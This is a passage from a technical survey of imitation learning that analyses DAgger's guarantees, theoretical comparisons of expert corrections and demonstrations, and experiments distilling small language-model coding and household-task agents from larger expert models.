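where $n_\beta$ is the number of rounds with $\beta_i$ above $1/T$. With 50-step runs, the penalty is $2/N$ if $\beta$ drops to zero after the first round, about $15/N$ if it halves each round, and about $94/N$ if it shrinks by a tenth each round. With the last schedule, the guarantee is empty for the first 94 rounds. These figures are cautious. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, prove that the average of a loss between 0 and 1 can shift by only half the distance, and the penalty above uses all of it.

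The penalty disappears in the long run only if the average of the $\beta_i$ goes to zero. If an overseer keeps helping at a fixed rate, the data come from the overseer and agent acting together, and the guarantee for the agent alone always includes a penalty. The lemma also assumes that help comes at random moments. If an overseer steps in just when the agent is about to go wrong, even the runs without help are a biased sample of the agent's behaviour.

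### Which agent the guarantee covers

The bound applies to the best agent in the sequence. It also applies, on average, to an agent picked at random from the sequence and used for the whole run, because the proof bounds the average over rounds. Individual agents can still do much worse than the average. If the average error rate over 100 rounds is 2%, at least half the agents have a rate of 4% or less, but two could be wrong at every step, and the last agent could be one of them.

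Developers normally deploy the latest version, which has trained on the most data. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (Cheng and Boots, 2018) shows that this version can perform badly for the family of algorithms that includes DAgger. In the paper's example, the agent chooses a single number $x$ and uses it for both of its actions. The first action takes it to the state $10x$, and the penalty is the squared gap between that state and the second action. The expert chooses a number equal to the current state.

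The agent can choose $x = 0$, which has zero loss. But suppose it starts at $x = 1$. It reaches state 10, where the expert's label is 10, and retraining moves the agent to $x = 10$. It then reaches state 100, where the label is 100, and retraining on both labels moves it to their average, $x = 55$. The next value is 220. The loss is 81 at $x = 1$, 8,100 at $x = 10$, and about 245,000 at $x = 55$, so the first agent in the sequence is the best.

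The problem in this example is that a small change in the policy causes a large change in the states. Cheng and Boots define a stability constant that compares this sensitivity with the curvature of the loss. When the constant is below 1, the sequence of agents converges and the last agent has its own guarantee. When it is above 1, the agents keep getting worse on some tasks. *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* (2018) supports the same point. Ordinary regret isn't enough to determine whether the sequence converges, so the analysis needs dynamic regret, which compares each agent with the best policy for its own round.

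The developer can restore stability by letting the expert keep acting at a fixed rate, which adds a constant to the bound, or by keeping some ordinary demonstrations in the training data. Otherwise, the developer has to find the best agent by testing, and each candidate needs its own fresh runs because the agents visit different states. Testing 100 candidates on 20 runs of 50 steps each would take another 100,000 labels.

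### The original experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting task. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person supplied the correct steering on a track that floats in space, so a kart that leaves it falls. The agent was a linear model that read a screen image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels and set the steering five times a second. Each round added one lap of data, about 1,000 labelled states.

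As in Bagnell's racing-game example, more recorded laps didn't help behaviour cloning, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike. The DAgger agent almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. An agent trained with SMILe, an earlier method that produces a random mixture of policies, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The agent saw only features of the screen and controlled four buttons. The score was the distance Mario travelled on randomly generated stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. With behaviour cloning, Mario often got stuck. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so its runs never showed how to get away from one at close range, and training on more runs didn't help.

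With 5,000 labelled states per round for 20 rounds, DAgger reached 2,980 units when $\beta$ dropped to zero after the first round and 3,030 when it halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that halving did slightly better because the expert's occasional actions freed Mario when he was stuck, which made the early data more varied. When $\beta$ shrank by a tenth each round, the agent learned much more slowly and was still improving at the end.

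The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the model read each word from left to right and used its prediction of one letter to help predict the next. Accuracy per letter was 82% when the model did not use the previous letter, 83.6% when it trained with correct previous letters, and 85.5% with DAgger. A wrong letter changes only a small part of the next input, so this task has less distribution shift to correct.

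These results are good evidence that corrections can teach recoveries that more demonstrations don't, but they are a poor test of the bound. A lap had about 1,000 steps, and 20 rounds is far fewer than the theorem requires for a run of that length, so DAgger did better than its worst case. Conditions were also favorable, because the game put the kart back on the track after each fall, which made mistakes easier to recover from, and in Mario a program supplied the 100,000 labels.

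### The premises

The guarantee needs the first six of these conditions, and anyone who trains this way in practice also needs the seventh.

1. The expert labels every state in the agent's runs.
2. The expert is correct: each label is the action she would really take, and her own performance is good enough to serve as the standard.
3. Some policy in the agent's class fits all the collected data, so that $\epsilon_N$ is small.
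4. The recovery cost $\mu$ is low.
5. The learner is no-regret.
6. There are many rounds, and the environment doesn't change.
7. The agent can make its mistakes safely while it trains, since the bound covers only the cost of the agent that comes out at the end.

Premise 2 can fail even when the expert is good at the task. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) had five people steer a robot arm by remote control, then asked them to reproduce their own commands through the interface for labelling recorded runs. The correlation between the original and reproduced commands was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for forward and backward movement. Someone labelling a recording doesn't see what her correction would have done, which makes the right correction harder to judge.

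Premise 3 is more demanding than it looks, because the data includes every state that a bad early agent reached. Laskey and colleagues construct a task with three left-or-right choices and an agent that must either always go left or always go right. The expert starts by going left. A quarter of the time, chance pushes it to the right instead, and the correct choice from there is to keep going right. "Always left" is the better policy, averaging 0.5 disagreements with the expert per run, against 1 for "always right".

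If the first few demonstrations include too many pushes, the agent learns "always right". Each of its runs then gets the labels left, right, right. Most labels are still "right", so the agent never changes its policy, however many corrections it gets. It also has no regret, because "always left" would disagree with the labels twice per run on the states it visits, rather than once. The theorem still holds, but $\epsilon_N$ is 1/3. More initial demonstrations make this outcome exponentially less likely. A richer policy class that can choose differently in different states could remove it.

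Premise 5 fails for some common losses. *No-Regret Dynamics in the Fenchel Game* (2021) notes that Follow-the-Leader's regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds when the loss is linear. For example, suppose two policies take turns being right. If the policy with the better record so far is always the one about to fail, the learner picks wrongly in every round, while either policy alone would be right half the time.

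Using the number of disagreements with the expert as the loss causes a related problem. Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, prove that when the policy class doesn't contain the expert, no method of choosing one policy per round from that class can guarantee that average regret will go to zero. In their construction, the states depend on which policy the learner picks, so each pick does badly on its own states, although a fixed policy would have done much better over the whole set. They solve this by drawing a new policy from a weighted mixture at every step of a run, which makes the loss linear in the weights. Suitable online algorithms, though not plain Follow-the-Leader, then bring the average regret to zero.

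A deep network's loss isn't strongly convex in its parameters, so for a language-model agent, premise 5 is an assumption about how well retraining works.

Of the two conditions in premise 6, the regret bound depends only on the number of rounds, so it would hold even if the environment changed every round. A stable environment matters later, when someone deploys the agent.

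## When corrections beat demonstrations, and when they do not

Corrections take more effort per step than demonstrations. DAgger's guarantee doesn't show whether the extra effort is worthwhile, because the expert might have got the same result by recording more demonstrations. The bounds given so far, $T^2\epsilon$ for behaviour cloning and $\mu T\epsilon$ for DAgger, both treat the error rate $\epsilon$ as given. To compare the methods fairly, we need to know how small each can make $\epsilon$ with the same amount of help from the expert. Theorists have given different answers since 2020, mainly because they count the expert's help differently and disagree about whether the agent could ever copy her exactly.

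### Runs with and without recovery

Rajaraman and colleagues compared the methods by the number of runs, $N$. Their agent is a lookup table with a separate entry for every state at every step, so it can copy the expert's action only where that action has been recorded and has to guess everywhere else. With $|S|$ states, the extra cost of behaviour cloning is at most about $|S|T^2/N$. They then let the agent query the expert in every state it reached during $N$ runs of its own. They proved that, in the worst case, no way of using the expert's answers, including DAgger, does any better.

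The difficulty comes from states that are still missing from the data. With 10 states and 1,000 runs, the agent has up to about a 1% chance per step of meeting a state with no label. In the worst-case task, a wrong guess leads to a dead end where every remaining step costs 1. The expected cost over 50 steps is 12.75, by the same sum as for behaviour cloning earlier. Labels from the dead end don't help because even the expert can't get out of it.

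Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, called that example pathological because a driver who makes a mistake can usually recover. They assumed a fixed recovery cost $\mu$ of at least 1. Queries then reduce the extra cost to about $\mu|S|T/N$. A method that uses only recordings can still have an extra cost of $|S|T^2/N$, because the agent never sees the expert recover. In the running example, the figure for recordings is $T/\mu = 25$ times as large as the figure for queries.

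Corrections clearly beat demonstrations here, but this result depends on the agent being a lookup table. Unlike any language model, such an agent learns nothing about having the wrong file open at step 11 from a label for "wrong file open" at step 10.

Corrections provide some information about the environment that an agent can also get in other ways. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that knows exactly how the environment responds to every action. Such an agent can work out a route back to familiar states, so demonstrations alone reduce its shortfall relative to the expert to about $|S|T^{3/2}/N$. For a 50-step run, that is about seven times lower than without this knowledge. A coding agent comes fairly close to this position if its developers can reset the environment and rerun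 commands as often as they like.

### Counting whole runs

Foster and colleagues gave the strongest argument for demonstrations. They studied behaviour cloning with log loss, which penalises the agent by $-\ln p$ when it gives probability $p$ to the action the expert took. This is the ordinary training objective for language models. If the expert always does the same thing in the same state and the agent's policy class $\Pi$ contains her policy, then after $n$ demonstrations, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

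$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le \frac{8R\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $R$ is the most by which the total cost of one run can differ from that of another. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then $R = T$ and the bound is linear in the horizon, not quadratic. If only the final result counts, as when a patch either passes its tests or doesn't, then $R = 1$ and the horizon does not appear in the bound. With a million policies and 95% confidence, about 7,000 demonstrations bring the running example's extra cost down to 1. About 14,000 bring the pass rate to within one percentage point of the expert's, whether the runs have 50 steps or 500, provided that longer runs don't require a larger policy class.

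The proof counts runs with any disagreement instead of steps. Let $\rho(\pi,\pi')$ be the probability that $\pi'$ would have acted differently at least once in a run where $\pi$ acts. If the agent and the expert agree throughout a run, their costs are equal. If they don't, their costs differ by at most $R$. The agent's extra cost is therefore at most $R\,\rho(\pi^*,\hat\pi)$.

This count is the same whichever policy is acting, because the two policies take the same path until they first disagree, so $\rho(\pi^*,\hat\pi) = \rho(\hat\pi,\pi^*)$. Per-step error rates can depend on which policy is acting. The agent that opens the wrong file half the time had a per-step error rate of 1% on the expert's states and 50% on its own, but it disagrees with the expert in half of all runs, whichever of them is acting.

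The last step connects log loss to this count. A policy's probability for all the actions in a run is the product of its per-step probabilities, so the log losses over the run sum to minus the logarithm of that product. Minimising the total therefore selects the policy under which the recorded runs were most likely. Standard results in statistics then show that the squared Hellinger distance between the agent's runs and the expert's, a measure of how different the two probability distributions are, is at most about $2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. Since $\rho$ is at most four times this distance, the constant in the bound is 8.

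The $T^2\epsilon$ bound still holds when we know only an agent's per-step error rate. But when the policy class contains the expert's policy, demonstrations quickly rule out the agents that would do the most damage. A policy that opens the wrong file on half of all tasks disagrees with about half the demonstrations, and its chance of matching ten in a row is 1 in 1,024.

### Why interaction may not improve on this

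Foster and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound. For any number of runs, there is a task with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and $\mu = 1$ in which every learner, interactive or not, has an extra cost of at least a constant times $T/n$.

For example, suppose one repository in 1,000 has an unusual build system where only one of two possible command forms is correct. Each command in the wrong form counts as one error and does no lasting harm. After 1,000 runs, there is a 37% chance that the agent has never seen such a repository. When one does come up, the agent has to guess the form, and a wrong guess causes an error on each of the run's 50 steps. This gap adds about 0.009 expected errors per run. Labels on the agent's own runs don't reduce that number, because such repositories come up equally often whether the agent or the expert is working.

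An agent could do better by looking for the answer. If a file that the expert never opens gives the right form, the agent could read it in its first run. Foster and colleagues construct such a task, in which an agent that explores deliberately can identify the expert's policy after a handful of runs. DAgger doesn't explore deliberately, so on that task it does no better than the lower bound.

Corrections still have an advantage when the policy has separate parameters for each step. The number of possible policies then multiplies with each step, so $\ln|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $T$, and the bound for behaviour cloning becomes quadratic in $T$ again. For a version of DAgger with log loss, $\mu$ replaces $R$ in the bound, which lowers it by a factor of 25 in the running example. This explains the earlier result for lookup tables. Language models use the same parameters at every step, so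 this advantage doesn't apply to them.

Randomness in the expert's choices can slow learning. The gap between the learner's performance and the expert's then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, so cutting it from 10 percentage points to 1 takes 100 times as many demonstrations instead of 10 times as many. The slower term depends on how much the random choices affect the outcome, and it vanishes if, for example, a developer picks at random between two equally good fixes. The lower bound for random experts also applies to interactive learners, so randomness alone is no reason to prefer corrections.

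In the experiments, Foster and colleagues gave the imitator the same network architecture as the expert. The gap between imitator and expert didn't grow noticeably with the length of the run on a walking task and an Atari game. It did grow on a task of closing brackets in the right order, and Foster and colleagues attribute this to the more complex network that longer sequences require. These results support the theory in cases where its main assumption holds by design.

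### Counting labelled states

Li and Zhang accept this result but object to counting runs, because labelling a whole run means labelling every state in it. Their algorithm, STAGGER, runs the current agent, picks one state at random from the run, and asks the expert what she would do there. It updates the agent before the next run. If the class has $B$ policies and contains the expert's, and the expert is deterministic, then after $N$ labels the extra cost is at most

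$$\frac{\mu T\,(\ln B + 2\ln(1/\delta))}{N}.$$

DAgger's bound has almost the same form, but its denominator is the number of runs, each with 50 labels. A single label therefore improves STAGGER's guarantee as much as a whole labelled run improves DAgger's. This is because all the labels from one DAgger run concern the same version of the agent, while STAGGER can use each label before collecting the next.

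Let $C$ be the cost of one such label relative to the cost of one step in a recorded demonstration. Li and Zhang compare the bounds and find that STAGGER is better when $C$ is well below $R/\mu$, which is 25 in the running example. The table leaves out constant factors and assumes each step has a cost between 0 and 1, so $R = T = 50$.

| What the agent is, and what counts as effort | Bound for demonstrations | Bound for corrections | Advantage of corrections when T = 50, μ = 2 |
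|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table, expert can't recover, N runs | \|S\|T²/N | \|S\|T²/N | None |
| Lookup table, expert can recover, N runs | \|S\|T²/N | μ\|S\|T/N | 25 times |
| Shared parameters, n runs | R ln\|Π\|/n | μT ln\|Π\|/n | None; the bound is twice as high |
| Shared parameters, N labelled states | RT ln\|Π\|/N | μT ln\|Π\|/N | 25 times, divided by C |

For a class of a million policies, the last row works out to about 1,400 labels from STAGGER or 690 complete demonstrations containing about 34,500 recorded steps.

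Whether $C$ is below 25 depends on how long a developer takes to understand the state. To label a random step of a 50-step run, she has to read about 25 earlier steps on average. If reading a step took her as long as demonstrating one, $C$ would be about 25 and corrections would lose their advantage. Longer runs wouldn't change this, because the reading and the break-even point both grow in proportion to $T$. Corrections are faster here because people can usually read a command and its output much faster than they can work out what to do next.

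For tasks graded only as pass or fail, $R$ is 1 and $\mu$ is the most that one mistake can lower the chance of passing. If $\mu$ is 10 percentage points, the break-even point is 10.

Li and Zhang also leave out the compute needed for the agent's own runs, and STAGGER does a full run for every label it collects. For a large language model, both the runs and an update after every label take a lot of compute. Developers would have to collect labels in batches, which loses some of the benefit.

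Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four simulated robot tasks with 1,000 steps per run. On several of them, it matched or beat behaviour cloning with half as many labels, and on Walker it still had an advantage if a label cost three times as much as a recorded step. The gains on Ant and Hopper were smaller. The theory would allow a much larger advantage with runs this long, so the worst-case formula is a poor guide to what corrections save in practice. Spencer and colleagues had already found that behaviour cloning does well on these tasks, so there was less room for improvement.

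### Starting from demonstrations

Developers can combine demonstrations and corrections. Li and Zhang's hybrid method, WARM-STAGGER, first discards every policy that disagrees with any recorded demonstration, then runs STAGGER on the rest. Its guarantee is close to the better of the guarantees for demonstrations alone and corrections alone. On some tasks it can do much better than either.

One example is a walk along the edge of a cliff. The expert walks the edge safely, and the path occasionally takes her onto a gentle slope and back. A wrong step on the edge is fatal, while one on the slope leads to a rest area that is easy to leave but that the expert never enters. An agent trained on recordings learns to walk the edge, then gets stuck in the rest area because no recording shows the way out. An agent trained only on corrections keeps falling off the cliff before it can learn much about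 the edge. The hybrid agent learns the edge from recordings, wanders into the rest area, and needs only a few labels to learn to leave it.

In a simulation with 200 edge states and 1,000 slope states, behaviour cloning still did badly even when its recordings covered 80% of the slope states. The hybrid method did much better when it started with 800 recorded steps, but with only 200 steps it still had to learn about the edge by falling.

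On the robot tasks, recordings and labels shared a fixed budget. When a label used as much of the budget as a recorded step, the hybrid did about as well as STAGGER. When a label used twice as much, the hybrid did best on all four tasks, given a suitable split of the budget. For a coding agent, this favours recording normal work first, especially the parts where a mistake is serious, and saving the expert's labels for situations that only the agent gets into.

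### When the policy class lacks the expert

Foster and colleagues assume realizability, as do Li and Zhang, but it may not hold for a smaller model. If all we know is that the best policy in the class disagrees with the expert on a fraction $\epsilon$ of her steps, Foster and colleagues' guarantee for ordinary behaviour cloning has a term $RT\epsilon$ that more data can't remove. In the running example that term is 25, the same as the original quadratic bound.

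Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, asked whether a better training method could avoid this. They measured the squared Hellinger distance between a policy's runs and the expert's, and compared the trained policy with the best one in the class. With log loss, the trained policy's distance can be larger than the best policy's by a factor proportional to $T$, even with unlimited demonstrations.

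Minimizing log loss can select the wrong policy. Suppose the expert is deterministic and the class contains only policies A and B. Policy A copies the expert perfectly in 999 runs out of 1,000, but in the other run it gives her action a probability of 1% at every step. Policy B gives her action a probability of 99.6% at every step of every run. B has the lower log loss, but it leaves the expert's path in 18% of runs, compared with about 0.1% for A.

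A is clearly the better policy, but training selects B because B has the lower average log loss. A's one bad run has a total log loss of 50 × ln 100, or about 230, which averages to 0.23 over all the runs. B's average is about 50 × 0.004 = 0.20. A's rare failure counts for more when runs are longer.

Suppose the best policy in the class has a squared distance of 0.001, which guarantees a pass rate within about 3 percentage points of the expert's. If training on 50-step runs multiplies the squared distance by 50, to 0.05, the pass rate is only guaranteed to be within about 22 points.

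Rohatgi and colleagues show that demonstrations alone contain enough information to avoid this. The ρ-estimator, a method from statistics, compares pairs of policies by the probability they give to whole runs, and limits how much any single run can count. It selects a policy whose error is within a constant factor of the best policy's, whatever the horizon. But it requires optimising over two policies at once, and the objective contains products of ratios, one for each step, which makes it impractical for large models.

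They also found limits on practical methods. For any method that fits the policy step by step with a loss for each step, there are tasks where the factor is proportional to $T$, even if the method has access to the expert's exact policy. This includes forward training, which is interactive, so asking the expert doesn't automatically solve the problem. However, in the tasks used for this proof, the best policy's squared distance is $2^{-T}$. For a 50-step run that is less than $10^{-15}$, and 50 times as much would still be negligible.

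Their other limit is on algorithms that run in polynomial time. For a simple class of sequence models, and under a standard assumption from cryptography, no such algorithm can keep the factor below every power of $T$. A factor of $\sqrt{T}$ might still be possible. The result doesn't cover learners with access to the expert's action probabilities, which a model used as the expert can often provide. Mixing a little of the expert's probability into the agent's during training prevents the worst failures of log loss, in which the agent gives almost no probability to an action the expert takes, but the proven factor for that method is still about $T$.

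Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether other interactive algorithms can avoid the factor of $T$. DAgger's original guarantee does not assume realizability, so the old argument for corrections is strongest when realizability fails, provided that some policy in the class fits the corrected states well.

### Agents smaller than their overseer, or different from it

The assumptions are most plausible when the overseer is a further-trained copy of the agent. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* that on-policy distillation, which trains a student model on its own outputs while a stronger teacher model scores every token, has had a major success in this setting. Since the two models share an architecture, the student can represent the teacher's policy. By Foster and colleagues' result, ordinary demonstrations should therefore be enough, but in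 practice on-policy distillation often works better. Sriraman and colleagues attribute this to noise in the teacher, which can make learning from demonstrations require a number of runs exponential in the horizon, while learning from queries requires only a polynomial number.

A smaller agent probably can't represent its teacher's policy, but it may not need to. Foster and colleagues give a two-step example where the expert's first action follows a complicated random rule and a simple second action can repair any mistake. An agent that learns from recordings has to learn the complicated rule, while an agent trained with DAgger can get the first step wrong and learn the repair in a few runs.

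Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, turn this idea into a general method. Their agent only needs to represent the expert's value function, which is the expected total reward after an action if the expert takes all later actions. This function can be much simpler than the expert's policy. For example, a developer's choice between two equally good commands may depend on habits that are hard to model, but the value is the same for both commands.

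Their algorithm, OVI, builds the policy one step at a time. It runs the steps it has built so far, and the expert gives her action in the states it reaches. OVI then repeatedly finds the candidate value function that rates the expert's actions furthest above the agent's, and shifts the agent towards actions that this function rates highly. Once no candidate rates the expert's actions much higher than the agent's, the agent's total reward must be close to the expert's, because one of the candidates is her true value function.

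The guarantee requires a number of queries that grows with $T^5$, which is over 300 million for a 50-step run, so it is of little practical use. But Viano and colleagues prove that interaction is essential here. Without it, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the number of states, even for two-step tasks with only two candidate value functions. An agent that earns the same reward in a different way reaches states the expert doesn't, and recordings of the expert contain no information about those states.

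One experiment compared behaviour cloning, DAgger and a simplified version of OVI on four standard control tasks. The expert network was 64 units wide, and the agents ranged from 64 units down to 2. At full width, behaviour cloning and DAgger both did well. Both got worse as the agent shrank, while OVI still did well at the smallest size. So correcting the agent on its own states did not make up for its lack of capacity when it still had to copy every action. These agents are tiny, and it isn't clear that the result carries over to language models.

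The evidence from distilling language models is also mixed. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compares teachers' and students' outputs as training data for smaller Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. It finds that the choice matters little with forward KL, a loss that penalises the student for giving low probability to likely teacher outputs. The student's own outputs work better with reverse KL, which penalises the student for producing outputs that are unlikely under the teacher.

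*When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) finds that training on a fixed set of outputs from the untrained student often works better than generating fresh outputs at every stage, and consistently works better than training on the teacher's outputs. One round of DAgger may therefore provide much of the benefit. A stronger teacher isn't always better. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the teacher's token scores can become noise if its outputs are too unlike the student's.

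Realizability is the least plausible assumption when the overseer is human, because her decisions can depend on conversations the agent never saw, and a larger model wouldn't fix that. If she avoids a certain library for one customer, neither recordings nor corrections can teach the agent when to avoid it unless something in its state identifies that customer's project. She can fix this more easily by writing the reason into the task description, which makes it part of the agent's state.

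## Experiments with language-model agents

In theory, corrections are most valuable when the agent drifts into states the expert never visits, an expert could still recover from those states, and the agent is able to learn how. Since late 2025, several groups have tested whether these conditions hold for language models, mostly with a small model as the agent and a larger one as the expert.

The most common benchmark in these experiments is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from public software projects. The agent gets the code and a description of the issue, and succeeds if its patch passes tests it can't see.

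### An expert takes over partway through

Lauffer and colleagues first measured the drift in two agents, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that had already learned from recordings of the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They collected 50 runs from each model on ten bug-fixing tasks. At every turn, an embedding model converted the whole history so far into 4,096 numbers, so that similar histories got similar numbers.

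The distance between the agents' histories and the expert's dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until about turn 30, and then kept rising more slowly. Random samples of the expert's own runs stayed close to each other, so ordinary randomness doesn't explain the gap. However, the measure can't separate mistakes from harmless differences in style, and an early difference stays in the history and counts again at every later turn. The growing distance is good evidence that cloning leaves the agent in unfamiliar states, but it doesn't measure how much harm those states do.

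To collect corrections, Lauffer and colleagues let the agent start each task and handed over to the expert at a random turn between 0 and 30. The expert received the agent's history, rewritten in the expert's format, with no indication that another model had produced it, and worked until the task ended. The researchers kept only the runs that passed the task's tests, removed runs with obvious loops, and trained the agent on the expert's turns alone.

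The 32-billion-parameter agent had already trained on 2,000 demonstrations before the experiment began.

| Further training of the 32B agent | SWE-bench Verified tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 demonstrations | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 demonstrations | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 demonstrations | 40.0% |
| Corrected runs and demonstrations, with loops left in | 36.4% |
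| Corrected runs and demonstrations, also training on the agent's own turns | 31.8% |

The model solved 20 more of the 500 tasks when corrected runs replaced about a third of its training demonstrations. Each score has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the gain is encouraging but not decisive. The comparison with earlier work is also less clear than it looks, because an earlier model trained on about 5,000 demonstrations had a published score of 40.2% but scored only 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues ran it themselves.

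The last row of the table fits the theory well. In DAgger, the agent visits the states but the expert supplies the actions to copy. Training the agent on its own turns as well, including those from before the expert took over, removed almost all the benefit. Every one of those runs had ended in a working patch, but the agent's early turns still weren't worth copying. The smaller agent was less sensitive, improving from 13.3% to 17% on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of tasks, with or without its own turns in the training data.

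A small share of looping runs hurt performance a lot. The filter removed runs in which the agent took the same action three times in a row or read files at least 20 times in a row, even though these runs had also passed the tests. They made up only 3.6% of the larger agent's data and 8.5% of the smaller agent's. Leaving them in lowered the smaller agent's score to 11%, below its starting score.

Later handovers should help more if the worst drift comes after turn 10. Lauffer and colleagues split the corrected runs by the turn at which the expert took over and trained a separate agent on each group, with equal numbers of demonstrations added. The agents scored 31% for turns 0 to 6, 32.4% for turns 7 to 15 and 32.6% for turns 16 to 30. Scores rose with later handovers, as expected, but the highest and lowest differed by only eight tasks, and none of the agents did much better than the 31.2%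 it started from. With only 744 runs in each training set, the experiment was probably too small to show whether later handovers help more.

Lauffer and colleagues say that DAgger's no-regret guarantee doesn't carry over to their method. After the handover, the expert's actions also affect which states are reached, so the data no longer come from the agent alone. They also collected corrections on runs by a fixed agent, whose mistakes became less typical of the new agent as training went on. More rounds of data collection would help with that. Keeping only successful runs adds another bias, because it excludes states from which even the expert couldn't recover.

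They accepted these drawbacks so they could use the tests, which can pass or fail a run that the expert finishes but can't check a single suggested action.

### The expert and the agent alternate

Li and colleagues stayed closer to the original algorithm, letting the expert and the agent alternate at random while the expert labelled every state. The agents were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the expert was a Qwen3 coding model with 30 billion. They ran five rounds of 512 tasks each. They also tried a single handover per run, much like Lauffer and colleagues' method.

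| Training method | 4B agent | 8B agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning from test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Demonstrations | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| One handover from agent to expert | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Expert and agent alternating at random | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The table shows the share of tasks solved out of 466 in SWE-bench Verified, excluding 34 that wouldn't run. Alternating solved about 18 more tasks than distillation with the smaller agent and about 17 more with the larger one. Reinforcement learning used fewer training tasks, so its result isn't a fair comparison.

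The demonstration row also needs care because Li and colleagues kept only the 684 demonstrations that passed their tests, whereas an alternating run only had to end in a valid patch. In a separate comparison with equal amounts of training data, the smaller agent reached 26% on a 100-task subset when trained on alternating runs, but with demonstrations it peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%.

Much of what the smaller agent learned was to submit a patch. Before training, it submitted a patch in 52% of its runs, and about 21% of those patches worked. Demonstrations raised the submission rate to 98%, but the share of submitted patches that worked rose only to 23%. With alternating runs, the submission rate was also 98%, and 28% of the patches worked. Corrections therefore improved the quality of the patches more than demonstrations did.

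Li and colleagues also measured the drift after training by letting the smaller agent work alone on 100 tasks and comparing the probabilities that it and the expert gave to the agent's tokens. The gap, measured as reverse KL, fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in demonstration training, then rose to 0.126. With alternating runs, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. Covariate shift would produce this pattern, though training too long on a fixed set of demonstrations might produce something similar.

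DAgger's guarantee can't explain the improvement, because the expert took too many turns for it to apply. The expert took every turn in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in each of the last three, but the guarantee's limit for a 50-step run is 2%. Even at 60%, the agent has only about a 1% chance of taking any given five turns in a row. When the agent makes a mistake, the expert usually steps in within a turn or two, so the data show how to recover from recent mistakes but contain little about mistakes that have built up over many turns. That seems to have been enough to help on these tasks.

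### Scoring the agent's own words

On-policy distillation, in which the expert scores every token the agent writes, is the closest relative of DAgger in common use. A 2025 article, Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, names DAgger as an inspiration and describes a simple version. For each token $x$ in context $s$, the agent's penalty is

$$\log \pi(x \mid s) - \log \pi^*(x \mid s).$$

If the agent gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the expert would have given it 0.05, the penalty is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. The average penalty over everything the agent writes is the reverse KL. Training makes heavily penalised tokens less likely.

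As in DAgger, the states come from the agent and the expert responds to each one. But in this version the expert scores the agent's actions instead of supplying its own. This feedback is evaluative, like a rejection, but far more detailed than one verdict on a whole command. The method also needs the expert's token probabilities, which are unavailable from humans and many commercial models.

On-policy distillation takes little computation because the expert only has to process text the model has already written. Thinking Machines started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had trained on 400,000 worked solutions and scored 60% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Distillation raised its score to 70% in about 150 training steps. By extrapolation, reaching 70% with demonstrations alone would have taken about 2 million solutions and 9 to 30 times as much computation. In math problems,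 only the model's own writing changes the state, whereas an agent's mistakes also change files, web pages and anything else its tools can reach.

The worked solutions were important because an agent can't raise the probability of a good action it never tries. For this reason, Thinking Machines generally distils into models that have already learned the subject from examples. Li and colleagues call this problem a cold start. A weak agent's early runs go wrong quickly, so the expert ends up scoring text from runs that can no longer succeed. After about 3,000 training samples, their distilled 4-billion-parameter agent solved 13% of the 100-task subset, compared with 20% for the one trained on alternating runs.

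Cold starts can be much worse than that. In *TCOD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distilled a 30-billion-parameter expert into a 1.7-billion-parameter agent on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores such as heating an egg. The expert succeeded on 40% of tasks. The gap between agent and expert grew during training, and the agent finished with a success rate of 0.3%. A 4-billion-parameter agent trained the same way reached 37%.

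Wang and colleagues addressed this by limiting how far the agent could go wrong. In one version, the agent played only the first few turns, and its runs grew longer as training progressed. In the other, the expert played the opening and the agent finished, with the handover moving earlier over time. Both raised the small agent's score to about 24% or 25%. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem, in which the expert assigns lower and lower probability to the agent's text as a run goes on, however long training lasts. It mixes expert and agent turns and slowly withdraws the expert, which is DAgger's original schedule.

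Distillation can also work very well in these games. With a 3-billion-parameter agent and an expert specially trained for ALFWorld, Wang and colleagues got 66% from plain distillation and 32% from demonstrations. Gradually lengthening the runs raised the distillation result to 81%. The agent's starting ability and the expert's skill at the task seem to matter at least as much as whether the agent trains on demonstrations or on its own runs.

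### What happens after the first mistake

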